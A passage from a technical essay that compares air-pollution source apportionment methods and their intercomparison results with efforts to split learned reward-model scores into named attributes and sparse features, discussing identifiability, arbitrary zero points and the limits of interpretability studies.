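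The spread of the estimates is a better guide to their accuracy. For each source, the organisers divided the standard deviation of the participants' estimates by their mean. This ratio averaged 0.77 for St Louis and 0.45 for the synthetic data. Even with clean data and a correct model, two groups' estimates of the same source could easily differ by half. In the synthetic round, the ratio was lowest for sulphate (0.28) and nitrate (0.31) and highest for salt (0.70).

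### Stated errors that were too small

In the synthetic round, the organisers also tested whether participants had stated reasonable uncertainties. They used the zeta-score, which divides the miss by the combined uncertainty of the estimate and the reference:

ζ = (x − X) / √(u_x² + u_X²).

Suppose an analyst estimates traffic exhaust at 12 micrograms and states an uncertainty of 13%, the average among participants. The true value is 6.63 micrograms, with a 20% uncertainty from the added noise. The z-score is 1.6, which would pass at Lens, but the zeta-score is 2.6, so the analyst's stated uncertainty was probably too small.

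Only 68% of the stated uncertainties were consistent with the noise in the data, and 19% were probably too small. For salt, 75% of the scores were in the worst category. Participants stated an average uncertainty of 13%, while their estimates of the same source typically varied by 45%. A few extreme estimates may account for part of this difference, but it is large enough to suggest that many of the stated uncertainties left out important sources of error, such as rotational ambiguity, which most of the programs could not estimate at the time.

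Chemical mass balance did best on this test, with more than 90% of its uncertainties acceptable, probably because its calculation includes the uncertainties of the measured profiles. But the organisers had supplied local profiles for every source, and analysts of real air often lack these.

### How much depends on the analyst

Belis and colleagues also compared results from different people who used the same program. In the synthetic round, the standard deviation of the mean source contribution was 1.4 to 1.7 micrograms within each of the three most popular programs, and 1.7 across all programs. They concluded that the analysts' subjective choices had a limited effect on average. But everyone had the same data, so differences among users of one program must come mainly from how they used it. Because results varied about as much within each program as across all of them, the choice among these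 programs seems to have mattered less than decisions such as how many factors to fit.

Outlying results often came from less experienced analysts, and some were simple mistakes. In the first round, one of the worst solutions probably contained an error in converting scaled values back to concentrations.

In the Lens exercise, the 33 groups that used receptor models received 116 daily samples with 98 species, and 31 of their 38 solutions came from EPA's PMF 5.0. The groups still made very different choices. *Results of the first European Source Apportionment intercomparison* (Belis, Pernigotti and colleagues, 2018), a technical report on the exercise, lists solutions with 5 to 12 factors and 20 to 98 species. The number of species had no clear effect on performance, but solutions with far more or fewer factors than the average of nine tended to have worse estimates.

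As in St Louis, the reference was an average of the participants' results, but the organisers first excluded 14% of the factors as potential outliers. The estimates of average contributions passed in 91% of cases. A stricter test compared the estimates day by day and required the typical error to be no larger than the standard deviation among participants; 72% passed. Analysts who had carried out more than ten studies always did well, while the others' results varied widely.

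### Comparing with models that start from emissions

At Lens, seven other groups used chemical transport models. These source models work forward from an emission inventory and the weather, without using the chemical measurements from the filters, and their estimates are averages for grid cells about 6 to 7 km wide. The two kinds of model therefore had nearly independent inputs, although the organisers had also given the receptor groups information on local emissions, which could have influenced how they named their factors.

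The transport models matched the receptor models reasonably well on average contributions, with 83% of the estimates passing, though this test was again lenient. Traffic was one of the best-matching sources, although one transport model's estimate was 40% above the receptor average and the others were 40% to 60% below. On the daily test, only 34% of the estimates passed with a broad list of sources and 25% with a more detailed one.

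| Source | Transport models compared with receptor models |
|---|---|
| Traffic, industry | Passed both tests |
| Sea salt | Similar on average, but daily changes matched poorly |
| Ships, power plants, biomass burning | Lower, but within the limits for averages |
| Soil dust, road dust | Lowest agreement, with some averages outside the limits |

Industry passed the daily test partly because the receptor groups' estimates for it varied so much. Their standard deviation was larger than their mean, which made the test easy to pass. The disagreement over dust probably came mostly from the transport models. Their inventory left out soil dust, so each model estimated it differently, and the inventory's road dust figures did not count dust that traffic stirs up again. The transport models also underestimated total particle mass, especially on the most polluted days, so most of the contributions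 they estimated were lower.

The transport models also gave different results from each other, because they defined a source's share in two ways. Some tagged each substance and followed it from its source to Lens. Others reduced one source's emissions, ran the simulation again, and calculated how much the pollution fell. Belis and colleagues propose calling the first result a "contribution" and the second an "impact".

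A source's tagged contribution and the impact of removing it can differ greatly when sources interact. For example, 10 micrograms of ammonium nitrate might form from farm ammonia and traffic nitrogen oxides. Ammonium makes up 22.5% of the mass, so tagging assigns 2.25 micrograms to farms and 7.75 to traffic. But ammonium nitrate needs both ingredients to form, so removing either source would eliminate all 10 micrograms. The two impacts add up to 20 micrograms, twice the amount in the air. Accounting exactly for all interactions among s sources takes 2^s − 1 simulations, or 255 for eight sources.

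At Lens, estimates for agriculture ranged from 0.6 to 1.8 micrograms, partly for this reason. Neither definition is wrong. A contribution describes where the material came from, while an impact is the predicted effect of cutting emissions. Anyone who attributes a reward score to interacting features would have to make the same choice.

### Why the field came to trust its results

Good results depend partly on the algorithm. In the 2015 tests, methods that ignored measurement uncertainties and allowed negative contributions performed below average. But most Lens groups used the same well-tested program, and some still reported doubtful sources. For example, eight of the 38 solutions had a coal factor, although coal supplied less than 5% of France's energy at the time. The evidence against such names came from energy statistics and maps.

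Comparing factors with a library of measured source profiles gives another check, one that does not depend on agreement among analysts. At Lens, factors with the same name generally resembled each other more than the library profiles, and only a limited number passed the correlation test against the library. The library profiles may come from places with different fuels or industries, so a mismatch does not prove that a factor is wrong. Still, the Lens result shows that many analysts can agree on a factor without good evidence that it matches a real source.

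Tests with known answers reveal errors that a consensus can hide. The organisers of the synthetic round knew the true amount of salt, so they could show that most groups had overestimated it. *Rolling vs seasonal PMF* applies the same approach to profiles that change over time. It compares fitting PMF in a moving window with fitting each season separately, using synthetic data and nine European data sets. Both methods could be checked against the true values in the synthetic data, and the two gave similar apportionments. Dinh and colleagues' 2025 experiment with invented substances was also a test with known answers.

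Known answers can also help to set the criteria for judging a model. *DeltaSA tool for source apportionment benchmarking, description and sensitivity analysis* (2018) used synthetic results to compare such criteria. Analysts can use DeltaSA to run their own method on a test data set and compare the output with reference values from the European exercises. For a reward model, nobody can collect a sample of "padding" at its source, so tests with known answers, such as training a model with a planted preference, would have to provide more of the evidence.

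## Whether a learned reward meets the method's assumptions

Source apportionment assumes that masses add up and are never negative, that each source's composition stays roughly constant, and that laboratories know roughly how accurate their measurements are. A reward model isn't guaranteed to meet any of these assumptions.

How much this matters depends on whether the analyst wants to know what the labelers prefer or what the trained network rewards. The labelers' preferences can be observed only through a limited set of comparisons. The network is a fixed function, so anyone with a copy can run it on as many new answers as they like, which air-quality scientists cannot do with the atmosphere.

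### Additivity

Additivity holds exactly at the reward head. Each layer of the network adds its output to a running total, and the head multiplies the final total by its weights. Nadaf therefore splits the score of a 32-layer model into a constant and 65 signed terms, one for the initial representation of the words and two for each layer. Together they sum to the score with no residual, which never happens with air samples.

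But just before the head, the network rescales the total to a standard size, and the scale depends on all the terms together. In an invented network whose running total has only two numbers, part A adds (3, 0), part B adds (0, 4), and the head uses only the first number. Dividing (3, 4) by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8), so the score is 0.6. The exact split attributes all of it to A and nothing to B. Without B, however, the total would be (3, 0), which rescales to (1, 0), so B lowers the score from 1 to 0.6. Nadaf lists this rescaling among the reasons why a component's term in the sum can differ from the effect of removing it.

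People also want to know about features of the text rather than layers, and those features can interact. Suppose a reward model gives 0 to a wrong answer whether it is curt or polite, 2 to a curt correct answer and 3 to a polite correct one. The extra point requires both politeness and correctness, much as ammonium nitrate requires emissions from both farms and traffic. Adding a third factor, "polite and correct", would make the contributions add up to the reward again, but the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of features.

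### Features that lower the score

Rudeness can contribute negatively to a reward model's score, whereas traffic can't remove lead from an air filter. If correctness contributes +5 and rudeness −4, the score is 1 and correctness accounts for 500% of it. If rudeness contributes −4.9 instead, the score is 0.1 and correctness accounts for 5,000% of it, even though correctness still contributes +5.

The analyst could instead take shares of the absolute values, which gives correctness 5/9, or 56%, and rudeness 44%. But these shares depend on how finely the analyst divides the features. Suppose the +5 for correctness consists of +8 for correct facts and −3 for a wrong date. The absolute values then add up to 15, and the share for rudeness falls to 27%. Dividing one pollution source into two never changes another source's share of the total mass.

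The best case for non-negativity is that a developer can build it in. Duan and colleagues calculate the reward by multiplying non-negative feature strengths by non-negative weights, so no term can be negative. In principle this need not worsen the fit, because a penalty can become a reward for the opposite. If "rude" is 1 for a rude answer and 0 for any other, then

−4 × rude = −4 + 4 × (1 − rude).

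The −4 on the right is the same for every answer, so dropping it doesn't change any comparison between answers. A rude correct answer now scores 5, all from correctness. A polite correct answer scores 9, with 56% from correctness and 44% from not being rude. These shares look reasonable, but nearly every answer now earns points for not being rude, and a factorization has trouble isolating something that is almost always present, like the torso in Donoho and Stodden's swimmer drawings.

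Rotational ambiguity also gets worse without non-negativity. In the earlier example with three mixed samples, the non-negativity constraint kept source 1's share of the second sample between 29% and 100%. If profiles and contributions could be negative, the share could be any number. An analyst with signed data needs some other constraint to limit the rotations.

### No natural zero

A clean filter holds zero micrograms, but Bradley–Terry scores have no such zero, since only their differences matter. If x is the prompt, y an answer and c(x) any amount that depends only on the prompt, then

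[r(x, y_A) + c(x)] − [r(x, y_B) + c(x)] = r(x, y_A) − r(x, y_B).

The rewards r(x, y) and r(x, y) + c(x) therefore fit any set of comparisons equally well. The consequence for shares follows directly. Suppose an answer earns 2 points for length and 1 for accuracy, so length accounts for 67% of its score. Now add the same amount to the accuracy term of every answer to that prompt:

| Added to every accuracy term | Score of this answer | Length's share |
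|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 200% |
| 0 | 3 | 67% |
| 3 | 6 | 33% |
| 17 | 20 | 10% |

In general, the share is 2/(3 + c). Each labeler would make the same choices under any of these rewards, so collecting more comparisons would not help distinguish between them.

A trained network outputs a definite number, but where its zero falls depends partly on accidents of training. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) points out that if several reward models settle on different values of c(x), taking the median or minimum of their scores is meaningless. Its remedy is a small penalty on the square of the sum of the two scores in each pair. For a single pair whose scores differ by 2, this pushes them towards +1 and −1, so the rejected answer gets a negative score. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) studies a similar problem, inferring rewards from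 observed behaviour. Its simplest choice of reward is the logarithm of each action's probability, which is never positive when the actions are discrete. Duan and colleagues' scores are never negative, but either convention can describe the same choices.

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, obtain a more meaningful zero by letting labelers reject all the answers. The reward of an answer is then

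R = log(probability of choosing it) − log(probability of rejecting everything).

If labelers choose an answer 60% of the time and reject all the answers 20% of the time, R is log 3, or about 1.1. A positive score means the answer is acceptable for that prompt. The HelpSteer2-Preference data set already had a label for pairs in which neither answer was valid, but its developers used the label only to remove those pairs.

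Even this zero applies only to the total. Adding 3 to every accuracy term and subtracting 3 from every length term leaves all the scores unchanged but changes each feature's share, so each feature would need its own zero. For air pollution that is simple, since no traffic means no traffic particles, but it is unclear what length of answer should count as contributing nothing.

Comparing two answers avoids the problem. Suppose we compare the answer above, which has 2 points for length and 1 for accuracy, with one that has 0.5 for length and 2 for accuracy. The first answer scores half a point higher because it gains 1.5 points from length and loses 1 on accuracy. Adding a constant to either term for both answers doesn't change these differences. Percentages are again of little use because one of the differences is negative, so it makes sense to report an attribution in points relative to a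 stated alternative.

### What comparisons can identify

The free constant is a case of "partial identifiability", meaning that even unlimited data would leave several answers possible. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) groups all reward functions that would produce the same data. The ambiguity is harmless for a particular use if every reward function in the group gives the same result.

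Training a language model is such a use, because in the ideal solution described earlier, adding c(x) multiplies every answer's weight by the same factor, which disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) proves that rewards differing only by c(x) lead to the same optimal policy. But a feature's share varies within the group, as the table above shows, so a reward model can be good for training and still have no well-defined shares.

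Skalse and colleagues analyse agents that act in steps and labelers who compare sequences of those steps. If the labelers' errors follow a formula like Bradley–Terry and the data are unlimited, comparisons between sequences of any length determine the reward of every possible step. This is partly because the labelers can compare a step with an empty sequence, which has a reward of zero. If they compare only complete sequences from a starting point, the total reward can shift by a constant, and reward can move from one step to another, without changing how the labelers would choose.

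For a language model, the starting point is the prompt, and labelers normally compare complete answers. Suppose an answer has three sentences and each earns 1 point. A different reward function could give them 3, −1 and 1 points, and make matching changes to other answers so that every answer's total stays the same, so comparisons of complete answers cannot show which sentence earned the points.

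Another result is that noisy choices can reveal more than perfect ones. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the difference in reward between two answers can be calculated from how often labelers prefer one to the other. Labelers who never made mistakes would always choose the better answer, which would reveal the order of the rewards but not the size of the difference. The calculated size therefore depends on the assumed form of the noise, which real labelers may not follow.

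*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, 2024) argues that a reward model needs only to rank answers correctly to be useful for optimization. Attribution also depends on the size of the differences between scores. Suppose correctness adds 2 points and politeness adds 1, so the four combinations score 0, 1, 2 and 3. Changing the top score to 10 preserves the ranking, but correctness now adds 2 points to a curt answer and 9 to a polite one. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) calls a preference model "identifiable" if its data suffice to infer a behaviourally equivalent reward. A proof of identifiability in this sense does not guarantee that the parts of the reward are identifiable.

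More recent work removes some of the ambiguity by adding information. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies reward models that predict both an average reward and a standard deviation for each answer. Comparisons alone cannot determine the zero or the scale; doubling all the averages and standard deviations, for instance, changes no preference. The paper proves that two thresholds are enough to fix both. For example, if an answer has an 84% chance of exceeding a threshold at 0 and a 50% chance of exceeding one at 2, its average must be 2 and its standard deviation about 2. In the paper's experiments, however, the threshold labels came from other reward models or AI judges, and the thresholds were percentiles of those models' scores, so the resulting zero is unique but still a convention.

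### Whether a feature always counts the same

PMF assumes that each source has one profile. For a reward model, the corresponding assumption is that a trait such as politeness earns the same number of points whether the reply is to a grieving customer or to a request for code.

This is doubtful for human preferences. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) estimates how strongly features of AI answers influence people's feedback. For each standard deviation increase in prompt length, the weight on answer length rose by 1.38 (standard error 0.18) and the weight on cautious wording rose by 0.49. The weight on relevance was 1.43 lower in conversations guided towards controversial topics than in unguided ones. Some weights were steadier; for example, the weight on lists and headings showed no clear change with prompt length.

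A reward model's feature weights may vary less across prompts than a person's do. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that if most of the preferred answers in the data are polite or detailed, Bradley–Terry training may raise the weights of those features for all prompts, including those where they are irrelevant. That would be a fault in the reward model, but it would make the model easier to factorize. Other reward models vary their weights by design. ArmoRM, the second model that Nadaf studied, predicts 19 objectives and combines them with weights that depend on the prompt, so it has no single reward direction.

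An analyst could fit separate profiles for separate kinds of prompt, as air scientists do for summer and winter. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) instead keeps the weights constant and lets the context change the features. For a robot carrying a cup, the same tilt could count for more near electronics. The reward is again a sum with constant weights, but the feature is no longer simply "tilt", and the analyst would have to explain what it now measures.

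The reward can also depend on which answers the labelers compared. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that this happens whenever no Bradley–Terry model fits the preferences exactly. In an invented example, labelers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 73% of the time. If C is rare in the data, the best fit puts A about one point above B. If C is very common, the fit mainly matches B's lead over C and C's lead over A, which puts B almost two points above A. An air analyst who collects more varied samples gets better evidence about the same sources, but a different sample of comparisons can reverse the reward's ranking of A and B.

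### Features that rise together

Longer answers usually contain more detail. Suppose every extra 100 words brings one extra detail and raises the score by 3 points. Length could add all 3 points, detail could add all 3, or length could add 5 and detail subtract 2. These explanations fit the scores equally well. Air data can present the same problem. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2013) note in *Effects of collinearity, unknown source and removed factors* that similar source profiles can make the results of chemical mass balance unreliable.

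Even if length and detail always occur together in the preference data, a researcher can test their effects separately by writing a long answer with few details and a short one with many, then scoring both with the reward model. This is probably the greatest advantage of studying reward models rather than air, because nobody can switch off the traffic for a day to measure what remains. But the artificial answers may be unlike anything in the training data, so their scores may be a poor guide to how the model scores ordinary answers.

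Other conditions for a unique factorization are harder to meet. Each feature should be completely absent from some answers that contain all the others. This is easy to arrange for bold text but impossible for length, because every answer has a nonzero length.

### Uncertainties and the number of factors

Activations have no measurement error for PMF to weight them by, because running the same network on the same text gives the same values apart from rounding. Nadaf's experiments used a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits, but even that rounding is much smaller than the variation an analyst would want to ignore. If rounding error were used as the uncertainty, Q would be very large for any model with a manageable number of factors.

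The analyst therefore has to choose the weights on other grounds. Equal weights would favour activations that vary a lot. Dividing each activation by its standard deviation would treat all of them as equally important, including those that the reward head ignores. Neither kind of weight is an estimate of error, so there is no expected value of Q to compare the result with, and error intervals based on a fixed increase in Q lose their statistical meaning.

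Preference labels do have measurable uncertainty, at least when several people judge the same pair. If four of five annotators prefer an answer, the Bradley–Terry estimate of its score lead over the other answer is log 4, or 1.4 points, with a standard error of about 1.1. If 80 of 100 prefer it, the estimate is the same but the standard error falls to 0.25. Split votes may also reflect a real difference in taste. Fang and colleagues point out that the ordinary Bradley–Terry model can represent disagreement only by shrinking the gap between the two scores. An even split gives a gap of zero, whether all the annotators are indifferent or half of them strongly prefer each answer.

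The number of factors is also harder to choose for a learned reward than for air pollution. An air analyst can count the likely kinds of source from an emission inventory or a map. No such inventory exists for the features of an answer, and most features can be divided further. "Correctness", for example, might be split into correct arithmetic, correct dates and accurate quotations. ArmoRM's 19 objectives were a design decision, so their number is not evidence of how many things people value.

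### One score per answer is not enough

A list of scores is a table with one column, so factorization cannot determine how much each source contributed to a score. Suppose three answers score 3, 5 and 2. An analyst could say that length contributed 1, 4 and 0 and everything else contributed 2, 1 and 2, or choose almost any other split. With 1,000 answers and two factors, there are 1,000 numbers and 2,002 unknowns. Collecting more answers widens the gap, because each one adds one number and two unknowns. Similarly, the Forest Encyclopedia advises that chemical mass balance needs more measured components than sources.

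The analyst needs several measurements of each answer. They could be the network's activations, ratings of named attributes, or the scores of many reward models or annotators. The meaning of a factor depends on this choice:

| Columns of the table | What a factor would be | Are the entries non-negative? | Source of uncertainties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | A pattern of activity inside the network | Usually not | None, apart from rounding |
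| Rated attributes | Attributes that rise and fall together | Yes, on a suitable scale | Repeated ratings |
| Scores from many models or people | A taste that several of them share | Only after choosing a zero | Repeated judgments by people |

**Activations** are the closest to how the network calculates its score, and each answer has thousands of them. But factors that explain the activations may not explain the reward. The largest factors might distinguish French from English, or code from prose, and have no effect on the score. The analyst finds a factor's effect at the head by multiplying its pattern by the head's weights, and this effect can be positive or negative.

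Even strong assumptions may not separate the individual features. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) assumes that the activations are a reversible mixture of relevant and spurious factors, and that the reward depends only on the relevant ones. It also assumes data from several settings that differ only in the spurious factors. Under these and further conditions, the paper proves that the relevant factors are identifiable up to an invertible transformation. If correctness and politeness are relevant factors and padding is spurious, this result would help to separate the first two from padding, but the transformation could still mix them with each other.

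**Rated attributes** already have names, and an analyst can estimate their uncertainties by asking several people to rate the same answer. A factor might combine detail, length and the number of examples, which the analyst could call "thoroughness". The method can find only combinations of attributes that somebody thought to rate, so it is unlikely to reveal an unexpected bias. The zero is again a convention. Changing a scale from 0–4 to 1–5 adds 1 to every entry, which can change the factors even though no rater's opinion has changed.

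The ratings alone also leave out the reward. The analyst could add the score as another column, much as air scientists often include total particle mass, or fit it to the factors afterwards. Hopke describes fitting the total mass to the factors' contributions and adjusting the rotation until no factor has a negative coefficient. A negative coefficient is a sign that something is wrong with an air-pollution solution, but with a reward it may reflect a feature that the model penalizes, which the analyst would want to find.

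**Scores from many reward models** bring back the free constant in a more damaging form. Take two models that agree on every comparison, and two prompts with two answers each:

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, worse answer | 1 | 6 |
| Prompt 1, better answer | 2 | 7 |
| Prompt 2, worse answer | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt 2, better answer | 7 | 2 |

The models differ only in which prompt has 5 extra points, which has no effect on preferences. Yet one factor cannot reproduce the table, because the two columns are not proportional. A factorization would find two factors and suggest that the models have different preferences. Subtracting each model's average for each prompt turns both columns into −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, so one factor is enough. But half of the entries are now negative, so PMF no longer applies.

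A table of annotators' votes avoids arbitrary scores, and its uncertainties are easier to estimate. Its factors would describe groups of people who tend to agree, such as those who prefer short answers. Someone would still have to examine the answers each group preferred to find out what its members had in common. The result would also explain only the labels, not the network trained on them.

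## Splitting a reward into named attributes or sparse features

An analyst can list the parts of a reward in advance, such as correctness and politeness, and fit a weight to each, much as chemical mass balance starts from known source profiles. Or the analyst can let an algorithm find the parts, as positive matrix factorization (PMF) does, and then work out what each one means.

### Fitting weights to a list of attributes

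ArmoRM uses a list. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), the paper that introduced it, takes its 19 objectives from eight data sets. They include helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. Training has two stages, which the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes. First, a linear regression learns to predict the ratings from a language model's activations. Then a small network, the "gate", learns from ordinary preference pairs how much weight each rating should have. The score is

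r(x, y) = Σ_k g_k(x) a_k(x, y),

where a_k is the predicted rating of answer y on attribute k and g_k is the gate's weight for that attribute on prompt x. Suppose the gate gives correctness a weight of 0.7 and helpfulness 0.3. An answer with predicted ratings of 4 and 2 scores 2.8 + 0.6 = 3.4, and 2.8 of those points come from correctness.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs, well above an ordinary reward model built on the same network, so splitting a reward into named attributes need not make it less accurate. But each attribute rating is a prediction from thousands of unlabelled activations. If the correctness predictor has learned to respond to confident wording, the breakdown counts points the answer earned by sounding sure as points for correctness. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar objection,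 and adds that rating answers on many attributes is expensive and makes the data more subjective.

An analyst can also leave a reward model as it is, have people rate a sample of answers on the listed attributes, and regress the model's scores on the ratings. The coefficients estimate how many points each attribute adds. This method needs only scores from the model, so it works even when the developer keeps the weights secret.

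### When a rewarded property is missing from the list

Suppose a reward model adds 3 points for bold text and nothing for detail. Bold text appears in 80% of detailed answers and 20% of the others. An analyst who lists detail but not bold text will find that detailed answers score higher by

3 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 1.8 points,

and the regression will attribute all 1.8 to detail. Collecting more answers only narrows the error interval around the wrong number.

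The analyst can see from the residuals that something is missing, but not what it is. The regression predicts 2.4 points for a detailed answer, but the actual reward is 3 with bold text and 0 without it. If half the answers are detailed, detail explains only 36% of the variation. If bold text were equally common in detailed and undetailed answers, the coefficient for detail would correctly be zero, and the effect of bold text would appear only in the residuals.

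In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) observed that when they left length out of their regression, features related to length appeared as preferences in their own right.

### Attributes suggested by the data

One response is to derive the list from the preference data. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) compresses a set of preferences into written principles and uses them to detect biases in human feedback.

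Movva and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of a few active features from a learned dictionary. They represent each answer by a text embedding, a list of numbers that captures much of its meaning, and train the SAE on the difference between the two embeddings in each preference pair. The SAE learns 32 features per data set, with about four active for a typical pair. To label a feature, they give a language model five pairs in which it is strong and have the model write a description, such as "uses emojis". They then use logistic regression to estimate how each feature affects an answer's chance of being preferred, holding length constant.

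Movva and colleagues applied this to seven data sets and found conflicting preferences. In LMArena, where users vote on chatbots' answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 percentage points. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered it by 14 points. Developers who mix such data sets may be training on contradictory signals. Relabelling the harmful examples in the LMArena data raised a reward model's safety score by 37% with no loss in overall performance.

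The paper uses the AUC to measure how much the features explain. The AUC is the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The features averaged 0.672 and a full reward model averaged 0.766. By the paper's calculation, the features captured 67% of the reward model's improvement over chance.

A learned list can have gaps too. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and code, partly because text embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is right. The method therefore largely misses correctness, which most developers would want to reward. The effects are also correlations, so they can't be sure that a feature caused people's choices, but they point out that a model can learn to reward it either way.

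### The sparse-feature formula

Researchers can also train a sparse autoencoder on a reward model's own activations. Its encoder turns the activations h into a long list of feature activations f_i, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder stores a direction d_i for each feature and tries to rebuild h:

h ≈ Σ_i f_i d_i + b_dec,

where b_dec is a fixed list of constants. The reward head computes r = w·h + b, so substituting the rebuilt activations gives

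r ≈ Σ_i f_i (w·d_i) + w·b_dec + b.

Nadaf uses this formula and notes that w·d_i, the points per unit of feature i, can be calculated without running the reward model again. The activations f_i are normally zero or positive, while w·d_i can have either sign.

Take an invented reward model with only two activations, where w = (2, 1), b = 0 and b_dec = (0, 1). The constant is then 1. The dictionary has three features:

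| Feature | Direction | Points per unit | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct facts | (1, 0) | +2 | 3 units, +6 | 2 units, +4 |
| Politeness | (0, 1) | +1 | 0 units, 0 | 1 unit, +1 |
| Repetition | (−0.6, −0.8) | −2 | 1 unit, −2 | 0 units, 0 |
| Constant | | | +1 | +1 |
| Total | | | 5 | 6 |

Answer B scores one point more than answer A because it loses 2 points on facts but gains 1 for politeness and 2 for not repeating itself. The constant cancels in the comparison. For answer A, the rebuilt activations are (2.4, 0.2). If the real activations were (2.5, 0.1), the real score would be 5.1, and no feature would account for the last 0.1.

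The feature activations correspond to PMF's contributions and the feature directions to its profiles, but only the activations are non-negative. The dictionary also has more features than activations to explain. The main constraint on the possible solutions is sparsity, the requirement that only a few features are active at once.

### Why a correct total is weak evidence

The sum over features can be rearranged:

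Σ_i f_i (w·d_i) = w·(Σ_i f_i d_i).

The right-hand side depends only on the rebuilt activations, so any dictionary that rebuilds h correctly gives the correct score, whatever its features are. Another dictionary might describe answer A with a single feature, "correct but repetitive", pointing in the direction of (2.4, −0.8). This feature would contribute 4 points, the same as +6 and −2 together, but the breakdown would not show that repetition lowers the score.

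Even a random dictionary can pass this test. For Skywork's 4,096 activations, an analyst could pick 4,096 random directions at right angles to each other and add the opposite of each. Non-negative amounts of these 8,192 directions rebuild any set of activations exactly, and their contributions add up exactly to the score, but the directions mean nothing. Requiring sparsity rules out this dictionary, because about half of its directions are active for every answer. But sparsity, like the minimum-volume rule for air data, is a way of choosing among solutions. It leads to the right one only if the network represents an answer with a few features at a time. A second training run may also produce a different dictionary.

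Predicting preferences accurately is not strong evidence either. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SparseRM*, trained small reward heads on the activations of existing language models. They used public autoencoders and selected 128 features that were more often active in preferred answers and 128 that were more often active in rejected ones. The head received 256 numbers, each measuring how far an answer's activations pointed in one feature's direction. For comparison, they also tried other inputs. These are the accuracies with Gemma-2-9B, in percent:

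| Input to the head | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the original activations | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |
| Selected feature directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| The features' own activations | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |

Using random directions lowered the score by only 1.4 to 2.9 points, and on SafeRLHF they did better than the features' own activations. Liu and colleagues explain that these activations are mostly zero and so carry too little information.

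They also argue that the selected directions generalize better to new text than the full activations. When they used each reward model to filter training data for a language model, the one using the selected directions gave better results on all three data sets, by 0.3 to 1.2 points. The largest gain, on SafeRLHF, is about the size of the sampling error for 1,000 test pairs. The head is a small nonlinear network, so its score is not a simple sum over features.

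### Building the features into the reward model

Zhang and colleagues make the sum exact by design. They train a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of a Llama-3 model, remove all the later layers, and attach the reward head directly to the encoder. The score of their model, SARM, is

r = Σ_i z_i w_i,

where z_i is the activation of feature i and w_i is its learned weight. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, their settings give 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any answer. They trained the autoencoder on 50 million text sequences and the reward model on about 80,000 preference pairs.

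SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a later version of the benchmark, compared with 71.8 for the Skywork model that Nadaf studied and 66.5 for ArmoRM. With a randomly initialised encoder of the same size, SARM's score fell to 68.4. Training the features helped, although nearly three quarters of the difference came from two of the six categories, "Focus" and "Ties". The version with the random encoder still outscored ArmoRM, and its reward was still an exact sum over features. A reward model can therefore have an exact breakdown and a good benchmark score even when nobody trained its features to be meaningful.

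GPT-4o labelled SARM's features based on texts that activated them. Features labelled "calculations and programming" and "ethical considerations" had positive weights, and one labelled "harmful actions and advice" had a negative weight. Some texts fit their labels poorly. One text that activated the "ethical considerations" feature is an offer to answer any other questions, so the feature may partly reward a polite closing line.

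The researchers also edited a feature instead of only labelling it. They found the feature that differed most between chosen and rejected answers in a safety data set and multiplied its weight by a constant. Scores on the safety data rose, while scores on unrelated data barely changed. This confirms that the feature is mostly active in safety-related answers. It is weaker evidence of control over the model's preferences, because raising the scores of good and bad answers equally would also shift the scores upward without changing any ranking.

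Another possible problem with SARM is that the encoder stays frozen while the reward model trains, but the layers before it keep changing, and nothing requires the features to keep representing those layers well. GPT-4o labelled the features after this training, so the labels at least describe the final model. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that training without labels does not guarantee features that match human concepts.

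### Testing features by altering the training data

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, tested their features more thoroughly. They trained Llama-3.2 reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 safety-related preference pairs, and an autoencoder with 16,384 features on activations three quarters of the way through each network. They then ranked the features by

s_i = (h_i⁺ − h_i⁻) / (h_i⁺ + h_i⁻ + C),

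where h_i⁺ and h_i⁻ are the feature's total activation in chosen and rejected answers. C is the average of h_i⁺ + h_i⁻ over all features, which keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. If a feature totals 30 in chosen answers and 90 in rejected ones, and C is 80, its score is −0.3. GPT-4o rated the top-ranked features for relevance to safety, and the researchers kept the 32 that received the highest rating.

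They used these features to find the pairs in which the chosen answer looked much safer than the rejected one, swapped the labels on some of those pairs, and trained new reward models. If the features really identify safety, the new models should become worse at judging safety and little else. The results for the smaller model, as RewardBench scores, were:

| How the pairs were selected | Safety, 0.5% swapped | Safety, 5% swapped | Chat, 5% swapped |
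|---|---|---|---|
| No pairs swapped | 92.3 | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| At random | 93.2 | 92.8 | 84.1 |
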